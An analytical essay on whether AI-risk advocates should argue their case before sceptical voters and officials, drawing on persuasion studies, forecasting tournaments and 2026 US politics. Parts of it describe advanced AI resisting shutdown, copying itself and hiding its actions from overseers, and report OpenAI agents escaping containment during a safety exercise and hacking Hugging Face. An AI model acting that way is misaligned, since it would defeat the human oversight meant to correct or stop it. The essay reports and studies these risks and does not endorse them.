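# Whether AI risk advocates should engage sceptical audiences in political debate

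## Who is arguing with whom, and how the argument became public

The debate over catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence is about whether AI systems far more capable than people could escape human control, and what governments should do about it. AI risk advocates argue, in public or in private, for action against catastrophic harm from advanced AI. They most fear existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. For years advocates spoke mainly to researchers, company staff and officials. Since 2023 many of them have taken their case to voters, a good number of whom doubt it, and advocates disagree about whether that was wise.

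### What the advocates claim and ask for

In 2023, hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It is the best-known version of the claim that AI could cause human extinction. The reasoning behind the claim is that more intelligent beings tend to outcompete less intelligent ones, and that companies are on course to build a superintelligence, a system much smarter than any human.

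One of the clearer breakdowns of this reasoning comes from a critic. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, finds six premises in it:

- superintelligence is possible in principle and practical to build;
- it would be close to all-powerful from a human point of view;
- it would be hostile to human interests by default;
- engineers could align it with human values, but only with great difficulty;
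- current research methods can produce it;
- recent chatbots are a major step towards it.

He rates these from "pretty likely but not proven" down to "very unlikely but not disproven". A listener can accept five of them and reject the sixth, which is one reason sceptics have so little in common.

Advocates differ on the odds too. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10% to 20%. The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, thinks the chance of civilisational collapse if AI development stays unregulated is "likely to be a lot higher than 20%". Both estimates are personal judgements, and they do not measure the same thing.

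The requests run from modest to enormous. At the modest end are transparency rules and safety testing. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits advocates working inside government with results of this sort: the transparency regime in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, the UK's AI Security Institute, and the testing requirements in the EU's AI Act. Further along is the "off-switch", which MIRI (2024), in its *Communications Strategy*, describes as the legal and technical means to halt dangerous AI projects if governments ever decide to. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, is among the oldest organisations in the field.)

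In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's Senate office, gives the maximum penalty for individuals as 20 years in prison. MIRI wants a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development. It expects ordinary legislation to be weakened into compromises that save nobody, so these proposals are not milder and stronger versions of one programme.

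### Where the argument now takes place

In a contested political environment, organised opponents answer the advocate, and the audience has party or group loyalties at stake. A technical argument takes place among people who share a background and standards and want to find out which claim is true.

AI policy is plainly contested in Washington in 2026. In April, Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, held a panel on the "existential threat" from AI. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the investor Marc Andreessen criticised him for inviting Chinese scientists. On 15 September, Sanders and Steve Bannon, the nationalist strategist who once advised Donald Trump in the White House, spoke one after the other at a Future of Life Institute event. Both wanted curbs on AI. According to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve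 Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026), Sanders hoped Trump and Xi Jinping would negotiate a treaty for a pause, while Bannon wanted Chinese nationals out of American laboratories. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, had already told CNN that a moratorium would hand China the lead.

Neither of those replies addresses whether a superintelligence would be dangerous, so an advocate with a perfect answer to that technical question would still have no response to Johnson or Bessent.

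### The sceptical audiences

A sceptical audience is made up of people who doubt that AI risk is real or urgent, or who distrust those who describe it. At least five groups fit this description, and what might persuade one can fail to persuade another.

Researchers who reject the argument are the most awkward critics for advocates, whose own case relies on expert authority. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) states that most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. These experts think such forecasts overrate existing technology and underrate the complexity of the real world. The article cites no survey for "most", and the claim covers only "imminent" danger, so a researcher could agree with it and still have signed the 2023 statement. MIRI says in its communications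 plan that it has no hope of convincing a supermajority of credentialed AI experts, and no need to.

People who think AI is overhyped instead dispute how much the technology can do. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2023) called AI an incremental development in a decades-long trend and said that humans usually turn out to play a central role in its most striking feats. That view is harder to maintain after July 2026, when more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). Landau-Taylor grants that superintelligence may be possible but says that nobody has a justified model of when it will arrive. His doubt has held up better, because an impressive new system does not by itself provide such a model.

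Others put present harms first. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that stories about superintelligence deliberately serve political ends, and that governments have focused their energy on speculative future systems. When Sanders took up extinction risk, the AI critics Bender and Hanna (2026) devoted a podcast episode, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, to what they called his "descent into doomerism". Merve Hickok runs the Center for AI & Digital Policy, which campaigns for accountability in AI. She told the Inquirer that the fight between well-funded camps was undermining policy just when AI's effects on civil rights needed more attention. So a listener like Hickok may want strict rules as much as any risk advocate does, but disagree about their purpose.

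Those who favour fast development mostly point to its benefits or to rivalry. Johnson says he supports guardrails as long as companies, not Congress, enforce them, and he opposes a moratorium because he thinks China would pull ahead. His opposition seems to depend on what China would do if the United States stopped. Evidence about how AI systems misbehave does not address that question, at least not directly.

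Some people distrust the advocates themselves, and more evidence about AI does little to persuade them. Much of the early money and talent in AI safety came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by quantitative reasoning, and several AI companies grew out of the same circles. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a comparison by Daniel Filan, a researcher at the evaluation group METR. If people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, he suggests, an observer might suspect that something had gone wrong. Industry-backed political committees go further and accuse advocates of seeking regulation that would favour Anthropic, whose early investors included some of the movement's largest donors.

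One person can hold several of these positions, and Landau-Taylor holds at least three. Much of the general public fits none of them neatly. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* cites an NBC survey in which 26% of Americans had a positive impression of AI and 46% had a negative one. Yet research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing professionals who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk last among its possible concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. People can rank the risk last and still believe in it. The ranking may only mean that the issue has low salience, meaning it weighs little with people when they vote or act.

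### Sincere doubt and doubt for gain

In *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, Baum (2018) distinguishes intellectual scepticism, which aims to understand the subject better, from politicised scepticism, which people voice in public for some other purpose. His model for the second kind is the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s promoted the idea that the science on cancer was unsettled and that regulation should therefore wait. He saw two possible motives for politicised scepticism about AI. Companies might want to protect their profits, and academics might want to protect their field's reputation and funding, which had suffered before when grand predictions failed.

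In 2018 Baum found only hints of politicised doubt about superintelligence, nothing close to what had happened with climate change. He thought such doubt would be unusually effective if it emerged, because the people who best understand the technology are the ones building it, which was never true of tobacco. Some computer scientists have also sincerely doubted superintelligence for decades, the uncertainty is very hard to resolve by experiment, and some of the companies involved control the channels through which the public gets its news.

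Sceptics at that time were not running advertising campaigns or other big-money operations, but that has changed. By spring 2026 Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (US committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates), had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed $140 million, according to Transformer. Opponents of regulation therefore have serious money, but that is not evidence of whether a particular doubter is sincere. A donor can believe that the risk is imaginary and also profit when others believe the same.

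Advocates under attack may be too quick to class every sceptic with tobacco lobbyists. Baum himself warned that motives mix and that the sceptics might turn out to be right. Yet he comes close to this error when he suggests the psychologist Steven Pinker as a possible case of politicised doubt, largely because Pinker's reasoning on the subject looked weak. Baum concedes that nobody has documented Pinker's motives, and sincere people often make weak arguments. Critics also question advocates' motives, saying that talk of doom is a form of hype for the AI industry. Treating an honest researcher as a lobbyist also means ignoring an objection that may be correct.

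### From private to public persuasion

Advocates gave two reasons for their early reluctance to address the public. They feared that attention would set off a race to build the technology they were worried about, and they thought that a small number of researchers, executives and officials mattered most anyway. The fear had some basis, since Nick Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014) helped inspire OpenAI. Landau-Taylor recalls asking two leaders of the movement in 2013, one of them then the head of MIRI, whether raising awareness might speed up development. By his account, both already knew the argument and gave no reason to think the benefits would outweigh the risk. This is one critic's memory of private conversations, but it suggests that the worry was familiar early on.

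In those years, MIRI directed its outreach mainly at people who might do technical work on the problem. According to its *Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024), this changed because GPT-4 and its immediate predecessor were more impressive than some of its staff had expected, and the public proved more receptive.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, replied in TIME that this was far too little. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (Yudkowsky, 2023) called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium and was TIME's most visited page for a week. A one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI followed in May. By the end of the year Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had opened a forum by asking guests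 for their probability of doom.

In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) called broad public communication and policy change the "new top priority". One staff member dissented in a footnote to the January announcement, arguing that MIRI would do more good with technical research aimed at government advisers and company decision-makers than with philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

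That year's communications plan included a short book for general readers. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published it in 2025 as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Soares went on a book tour.

In February 2026 the two authors met Sanders at MIRI's offices in Berkeley. He had already said that very knowledgeable people fear humans will lose control of AI, as quoted in an earlier post on an effective altruism forum, *Bernie Sanders (I-VT) mentions AI loss of control risk*. The panel in April and the bill in September were much more public than the meeting.

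### The decisions an advocate faces

Advocates still argue over whether the turn to the public was right. Anyone who joins them now has roughly these questions to settle, in this order:

1. Is this a technical argument, or persuasion of people who will judge it by other standards?
2. Should the effort go to officials and their advisers, or to the general public?
3. Is it worth debating a sceptic in front of an audience, as advocates did at the Munk Debate in 2023?
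4. Should the message be about extinction, about harms people already see, or about both?
5. How can one speak to supporters of both parties without the issue becoming the property of one?
6. Should advocates enter elections, as both sides have done in 2026?
7. What would show that the advocacy is doing harm, and when should it stop?

Staying out is a possible answer at every point from the second question on.

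## How persuading the public differs from technical argument

Two researchers who disagree about AI risk can spend an afternoon looking for the premise on which they part. An advocate on the radio has two minutes, and most of the listeners will never reply. The differences go beyond length:

| | Technical argument | Public persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Find out which claim is true | Win assent to a claim or a policy |
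| Whom the speaker hopes to move | The opponent, and sometimes the speaker too | Onlookers |
| Time | Hours to months | Minutes, often only once |
| Vocabulary | Shared terms, or time to define them | Everyday words |
| Uncertainty | A probability that others can dispute | A hedge that listeners may take for weakness or evasion |
| Trust in the speaker | Useful, but others can check the reasoning | Often a substitute for checking |
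| Success | A changed probability | A changed priority, or an act |

Many real exchanges combine features of public persuasion and technical argument. Two experts on a podcast, for example, may keep to technical standards throughout, but most of the people they could influence are listeners who can't ask questions.

The last row probably causes the most confusion. One listener may go from thinking a catastrophe impossible to giving it a 5% chance, and still care more about the rent. Another may never think about probabilities and still write to a senator that evening. A researcher would count the first listener's new estimate as progress, but a campaigner would prefer the second listener's letter.

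### One claim, argued twice

Advocates often claim that a sufficiently capable AI system would resist shutdown. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the usual reasoning before they turn to its critics. The steps that bear on shutdown are roughly these:

1. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, so a system may end up with a goal that its makers did not intend. King Midas had this problem when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat.
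2. Some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. They include staying in operation, gaining resources and keeping the final goal unchanged. The name for this idea is instrumental convergence.
3. When people notice the mistake and try to shut the system down or change its goal, the system therefore has a reason to resist.
4. If the system is also far more capable than people, it will probably succeed.

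A technical critic can attack this argument at any point. Step 2 assumes that the system has goals of its own, which many AI researchers doubt. Step 3 gives the system a reason to resist shutdown, but it could have stronger reasons to comply, particularly if engineers learn to train it that way. Step 4 needs a separate argument that such capable systems are coming, which Swoboda and colleagues trace to the idea of an AI that repeatedly improves itself. These objections still leave the claim that a good planner with an unintended, lasting goal would tend to resist shutdown unless its designers had found a way to prevent it.

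Here is how an advocate might answer the same question in public, in just under two minutes:

> People often ask why we couldn't just pull the plug. With most software you can, but a system that plans well and has a job to finish may try to prevent it. Say a company tells an AI to win as many contracts as possible. A good planner will notice that it can't win contracts once it's off, so it has a reason to keep itself running even though nobody told it to. It might copy itself to another machine, or hide what it's doing from the people who could stop it. It doesn't have to hate anyone or fear death to do this. Engineers may be able to build one that lets us switch it off every time. Good people are working on that, and some experts think I'm worrying about nothing. But I haven't seen a method I'd trust with a machine that outsmarts the people watching it, and several companies say they want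 to build that machine. I'd like them to prove first that the off switch works, as we ask of lifts and power stations.

The public version leaves out quite a lot of the technical argument. The phrase "has a job to finish" only implies the assumption about goals, so a listener who thinks of AI as a mere tool may feel unconvinced without knowing why. Many listeners will remember "has a reason to" as "will". The word "outsmarts" is all that remains of the difference between trying to resist and succeeding, and "some experts think I'm worrying about nothing" replaces a research literature of objections.

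The technical term "instrumental convergence" is also missing, but that matters much less. In a survey of AI experts described below, 51% agreed that self-preservation drives would emerge in advanced AI, although most of them barely knew the term.

### Technical argument often fails to produce agreement

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two ideally rational people who start from the same prior probabilities must give a claim the same probability if their estimates are common knowledge. This means that each knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that this result helps very little in practice, because real people start from different priors and struggle to make their honest estimates common knowledge.

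In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to predict long-run risks, tried to bring the two sides of the AI debate together. It held a tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and rewarded both accuracy and persuasive argument. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the two groups were supposed to converge but in most risk categories did not. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

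Some readers objected that the participants had never properly engaged with the case for AI risk. So the institute ran a smaller and far more intensive study in April and May 2023, and released the results in March 2024. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the study as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven participants were sceptics, including nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The other eleven were concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had recommended many of them.

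No public debate comes close to the conditions in this study, where the median sceptic spent 80 hours over eight weeks and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued on a private forum and met in pairs by video call every two weeks, when each had to summarise the other's view. Moderators stepped in when discussions became combative.

The median sceptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Even these small changes had little to do with the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them credited the attention AI had begun to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

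The two sides differed over what counts as evidence. The concerned group would put weight on a theoretical argument with several steps, while sceptics thought such arguments a poor guide to the future and wanted to see real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. Misunderstanding does not explain their disagreement very well, because in a closing survey each side listed the other's best arguments much as the other side would have.

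Demonstrations of what AI can do might not settle much. In a study by Rosenberg and colleagues, participants estimated the chance that METR or a similar evaluation group would find by 2030 that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. A positive finding would have raised the median sceptic's estimate of the chance of catastrophe about tenfold, to 1%, while the concerned group's would have been 25%. The question was one of the study's best cruxes, or claims on which a disagreement depends, yet the researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. The two sides might also interpret the same event differently. If told that an AI had resisted shutdown, a worried person may imagine it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic may imagine something harmless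 that only technically fits the description.

Trust mattered too, even among people who had months to check each other's reasoning. Each group said it would learn a great deal from seeing its own respected peers change their minds.

The sceptics and the concerned gave different probabilities but agreed to some extent about priorities. One sceptic wrote that policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%, since both were "too damn high". The groups' median forecasts of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years were also close, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned. An advocate could have found some support for a safety law among these sceptics without changing their forecasts.

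A study of twenty-two people, chosen because they disagreed strongly, cannot show how often experts in general change their minds. Its narrow definition of catastrophe covered extinction and near-total collapse, but not a future in which people survive without control of it. AI has also since progressed faster than most forecasters expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 2022 forecasts on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, and found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. That is a reason to trust the sceptics' sense of pace less, but it doesn't settle who is right about 2100, because a high score on a mathematics benchmark is weak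 evidence about whether a system will turn on people.

Scholars who argue about other subjects report similar experiences. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* collected researchers' accounts of joint projects with their opponents. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated". Often both theories survived, and the researchers had a clearer idea of where each one held.

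Perhaps most experts are easier to persuade than the institute's sceptics, because they have never heard the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with this possibility in mind, mostly academic researchers in machine learning. According to the abstract, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the results table has 77%), and only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. The detailed results show that 21% is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

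Field suspects that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. Among respondents who knew about "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. But worried people are also more likely to read about safety, so their worry could explain their familiarity instead.

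Field also gave respondents one of four short passages to read. Three warned about technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the change was not statistically significant. Only about 10% of those contacted answered the survey, and people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply, which would bias the sample.

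Appealing to values may do little to persuade sceptics who have mostly heard the arguments or would be unmoved by them. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed what leading optimists and pessimists about AI had argued on Lex Fridman's podcast and found that they differed mainly over causes and forecasts, and less over morals. Podcast guests aren't the general public, but someone who expects AI to stay under control already agrees that human extinction would be bad, and hearing it again will not change their forecast.

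### How far speakers move listeners

Persuasion experiments produce measurable changes in opinion within minutes. The best recent figures for skilled speakers come from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a stranger (median length 14 minutes), and then rated it again. The results show how many more points their ratings moved than those of a control group that chatted about something neutral.

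| Human persuaders | Preparation | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 4 days' notice, about 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 7 days' notice | 6.9 points |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 21 days' notice, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours | 9.7 points |

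Skill helps, since the debaters moved people nearly twice as far as ordinary workers did. (The debaters' extra gain after coaching was small enough to be chance.) But even on topics they had chosen as the easiest to win, these world-class debaters moved the average listener by less than a tenth of the scale. None of the topics was AI risk, and an advocate facing a sceptical audience should probably expect a smaller effect.

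The shift in opinion didn't last. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 listeners again five to ten months later, the effect of human persuaders had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which they could not distinguish from zero. The effect on donations also faded. Canvassers who asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children raised about 7 pence more per person than the control conversation did, but about four and a half months later they had no detectable effect on a new donation decision.

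Persuasion may not always fade. Earlier field experiments cited in the same paper found that long conversations with canvassers could durably shift political attitudes. But a campaign evidently can't rely on one good conversation, so if it needs people to act, it would do well to ask them soon or keep coming back.

The need to win people's attention limits the result even more. Participants in these experiments had agreed to have a conversation, but most voters will never spend 14 minutes discussing superintelligence with a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. On the figures above, an ordinary speaker who reaches twice as many people as an elite debater produces slightly more total movement (2 × 4.7 = 9.4 points, against 8.3). Advocates might therefore gain more from finding a second audience than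 from polishing their speech.

The third factor persuasion researchers study is source credibility, or how expert and trustworthy listeners think a speaker is. It seems to matter, but perhaps only by making people more willing to hear an argument. In Field's survey, readers found a passage by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, the most agreeable of four passages, but it did not change their beliefs measurably more than the others did.

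Suspicion of the speaker's motives is harder to measure. In the debates reported in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people who thought their opponent was an AI had 37% higher odds of moving towards the opponent's view than people who thought it was human. They may have been less suspicious of a machine, or they may have agreed first and then guessed that their opponent was an AI. It isn't possible to tell which from the data.

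*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that conversations full of tailored evidence reduced belief in conspiracy theories, even when participants thought the chatbot was a human. This is somewhat encouraging for human speakers, because it suggests that the effect does not depend on people seeing a chatbot as less biased or partisan than a person. It also shows that evidence can change beliefs that many psychologists had thought almost immune to it. Advocates have a harder job, because a forecast about superintelligence cannot be checked against the record as a claim about a past event can.

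### Simplifying and misleading

A researcher might refuse to speak in public because they think it means saying things they would never defend among colleagues. This worry is partly justified. A speaker with two minutes has to leave out most of the argument, the audience cannot check what remains, and a campaign that measures only how many people agree will favour whichever version is most persuasive.

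A speaker can simplify an argument without deceiving listeners, as long as they come away with a rough version of what the speaker believes. If they come away with a belief the speaker would reject, the speaker has misled them, even if every sentence was true. One workable test is whether listeners would feel better informed or cheated if they later learned everything the speaker left out.

The off-switch answer mostly passes the test. Nobody would feel cheated to learn that the idea has a technical name, but some might on learning that the argument assumes an AI with goals of its own, which many researchers reject. One more sentence acknowledging this would fix the problem. Presenting "AI will fight to stay alive" as settled fact fails the test. Citing the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as proof that AI resists shutdown would also fail, because escaping containment, as those agents did,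 is different from defying an operator who is trying to turn them off.

Field's survey is just as easy to misuse. An advocate can fairly say that in one small survey, nearly four in five AI experts thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Saying "four in five experts fear an AI catastrophe" would misrepresent the data, because 43% of the same sample agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

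Technical writing can be careless too. Field's own abstract misreports "knew it well or fairly well" as "had heard of". Swoboda and colleagues complain that academics on both sides use "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably. But in technical argument, opponents will catch such slips, often within minutes. Public speakers have to catch their own, at least until a rival campaign finds the recording.

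An advocate can acknowledge uncertainty in less than ten seconds by saying, "I think this is a serious risk, some experts disagree, and nobody can give you a reliable number." This may make the argument slightly less persuasive during the debate. But if the effect of most single conversations fades within a year, while an exaggeration stays on record for opponents to quote, overclaiming looks like a poor strategy even for an advocate who cares only about winning.

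## Choosing between officials and the general public

In a year, an advocate could brief a hundred legislators or try to reach a million voters. Some organisations do both. The dispute is mostly about whether a public campaign would undermine quieter work with legislators, ministers, civil servants and the experts who advise them. Some who think it would are as frightened of AI as the protesters are.

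### The case for officials and experts

Speed is the simplest reason to start with officials. *Should AI safety be a mass movement?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that lobbying policymakers takes less time than persuading a whole country, and that voters' opinions only partly determine policy. Speed matters a lot if dangerous systems may be a few years away.

Officials also give the advocate more time. In a half-hour briefing, the advocate can explain most of what a two-minute radio answer leaves out, and the official can ask what "loss of control" means. Officials can act on details that wouldn't fit on a placard, such as which agency a company must tell when a safety test goes badly. A conversation among fewer people is also less likely to spread false rumours or split along party lines.

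The essay's most interesting argument is that civil servants dealt quietly with the best-handled risks, including biological weapons and asteroid impacts, although voters weren't demanding it. The same goes for President Biden's executive order on AI and American controls on chip exports. Officials have their own reasons to worry about the future, since they want to avoid scandals and keep the country strong.

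These precedents are weaker than they look. Nobody makes money from an asteroid impact, so no lobby opposes tracking asteroids. Some governments did want biological weapons, and the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against them while secretly running a huge programme. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, and no bloc of voters punished him for it. The chip controls are the strongest of the four precedents, because they cost a rich industry sales. But officials adopted them mainly to hold back China, and that motive would not obviously lead them to restrain American companies.

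### Leicht's argument against a movement

*Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), by the AI policy writer Anton Leicht, makes the fullest case against appealing to the public. According to Leicht, movement builders plan to find people who already have reservations about AI, teach them about catastrophic risk and organise them into local groups. When a bill comes up, they can then show legislators that votes are at stake.

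He first argues that most people who want AI regulated are not motivated by fear of losing control of a superintelligence. To grow large, a movement would therefore have to recruit people who worry about jobs, the environment, inequality or the power of technology companies, and keep its message simple enough for all of them.

People join a movement to get something specific, and leaders who change the demand can look like traitors. But useful AI policy keeps changing because the technology does. By 2025, a movement founded on a pause at the level of GPT-4, or on rules for every model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, would have been stuck with a demand that Leicht considers unworkable. He compares this to the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united very different people behind one policy and could not easily move them to another. That example is debatable,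 since much of the same coalition later regrouped around immigration. Populist movements may be quite good at adding demands, though the demands they choose may not be wise.

Progress would also be hard to measure. Road safety campaigners could count deaths, so they could tell whether they were succeeding as they moved from seatbelts to car design to speed limits. AI risk advocates would have no similar measure, because nobody can observe how many extinctions were prevented. Some apparent victories might be harmful. If companies stopped releasing their best models and only used them internally, it would look like restraint, but outsiders would know less about what the models could do.

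These problems lead to Leicht's main fear, that nobody could steer the movement. Its members would have joined for various reasons, and its leaders could not show them any progress on catastrophic risk. Related causes, such as hostility to big companies, would offer clearer demands and quicker wins, so the movement would gradually adopt them and drop the risk its founders cared about. Politicians could then satisfy it with AI laws that did nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

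This is the hardest part of his case to answer. PauseAI, a volunteer network that campaigns for an international halt to advanced AI development, has tried to prevent this with a single public demand, shared messaging guidance, and a rule that local chapters lose the right to its name if they stray. Yet a founding director of its Australian branch estimates that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other complaints, though he says volunteers still keep to extinction when they talk to politicians. So far, then, a mixed membership has not changed the branch's message, but the branch is young and small.

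Leicht also thinks a failed movement would do damage. In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws, and 99 senators voted to strike it out after Steve Bannon, Senator Marsha Blackburn and others voiced popular anger. He believes this worked because senators thought the anger was genuine. If safety donors had spent the previous year organising the populist right, the moratorium's supporters could have called the anger astroturfing, a paid campaign passed off as spontaneous. An anti-AI group's 5,000 votes matter to a legislator mainly as a possible sign of a wider mood, and a group that donors assembled is poor evidence of one.

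But the moratorium vote is also one of the clearest examples of public pressure achieving something that expert advice had not. And critics make the accusation whether or not it is fair. Transformer reports that Marc Andreessen has already dismissed efforts to communicate AI risk as "propaganda" paid for by "unaccountable dark money". Advocates who avoid movements will probably face the same accusation, although they can rebut it more easily if it is false. Naming donors early would help either way.

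The last drawback is that experts could lose ministers' trust because of activists' stunts, even if they have never been on a march themselves. Research on other causes suggests that radical activists can make moderates look reasonable, but only if audiences can tell the two apart. Few outsiders can tell AI safety groups apart, and many of the groups share funders. The field's reputation has already suffered from the fall of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who had funded some of it.

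Leicht prefers narrow groups that speak for a real constituency. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that worked on legislation against child sexual abuse imagery, and he suggests similar groups for workers and for artists worried about copyright. These groups would still engage in public politics, but each would represent a smaller part of the public. An artists' group may never care about superintelligence, but that would surprise nobody, and safety organisations would not have to answer for what the group did.

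He objects to funders and professional organisations deliberately building a movement. He accepts that democratic engagement with AI is important, and his argument hardly applies to someone who explains her worries at a town meeting on her own behalf.

### Why officials may need voters

An official can agree with a briefing and still not act on it. PauseAI says this happened at its conference in the European Parliament in February 2026, where the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with its position but asked for more public support. PauseAI raises money to build that support, which is a reason to treat its account with some care. But the problem it describes is common. A politician who takes on a large industry loses time and allies, and she gains nothing in return if no constituents care about the issue.

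Few senior congressional staff expected AI to be a top issue for American voters in the midterm elections. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) reports an April survey in which staff picked the three issues they thought would matter most to voters. Only 6% picked AI or data centres, while 93% picked inflation and the cost of living.

Critics of the quiet approach also say that industry wins private lobbying fights because it can send more people. Using British disclosures, lgonza and a co-author, who assessed the campaign group ControlAI, counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. At the science and technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. These figures suggest that advocates who rely on private access are competing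 where industry is strongest, although ministers are supposed to meet companies and the number of meetings does not show who persuaded whom.

Advocates who stay silent also risk letting other people define the issue. Transformer partly attributes the present situation to the AI safety community working behind closed doors, which left a gap that lobbyists and populist politicians filled. Alex McCoy, who builds left-wing coalitions for the advocacy group Humans First, says Congress will deal with AI regardless, and that the constituencies that take part will shape the law. He warns that if the AI safety community keeps out of politics, "its concerns will be left out".

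McCoy and Leicht both fear an AI law that ignores catastrophic risk. McCoy thinks this will happen if advocates stay out of the coalition, while Leicht thinks it will happen if they join one. Both could be right. When Transformer asked Leicht about the problem, he conceded that there was "a huge epistemic gap" between insiders and everyone else and said he had no solution.

### Do voters treat AI as a priority?

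Both camps appeal to opinion polls, and one figure would be especially useful to those who favour the public. It has the share of voters naming AI as a priority rising from 7% to 21%, and the credit for it goes to Navigator Research, a progressive polling project. Three of Navigator's publications from 2026 cover the subject, and the figure appears in none of them:

- In May, for Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026), 1,500 likely voters in contested districts chose the single most important issue for Congress. AI got 1%. It had not been among the answers in the four previous surveys, so this series cannot show a rise.
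- In August, for Navigator Research's *Expanding the Battleground* (2026), 2,400 likely voters in Alaska, Iowa, Ohio and Texas could choose five issues. AI was not in the top ten, and the tenth issue got 19%.
- After the November midterms, Navigator Research's *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (2026) reported on 3,000 people who had voted. They favoured more regulation against AI's risks by 48 points, but the question was about which side they agreed with, not how much they cared.

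The rise may still be real if Navigator asked a different question elsewhere. Until someone can identify the question and the dates, advocates shouldn't cite the rise.

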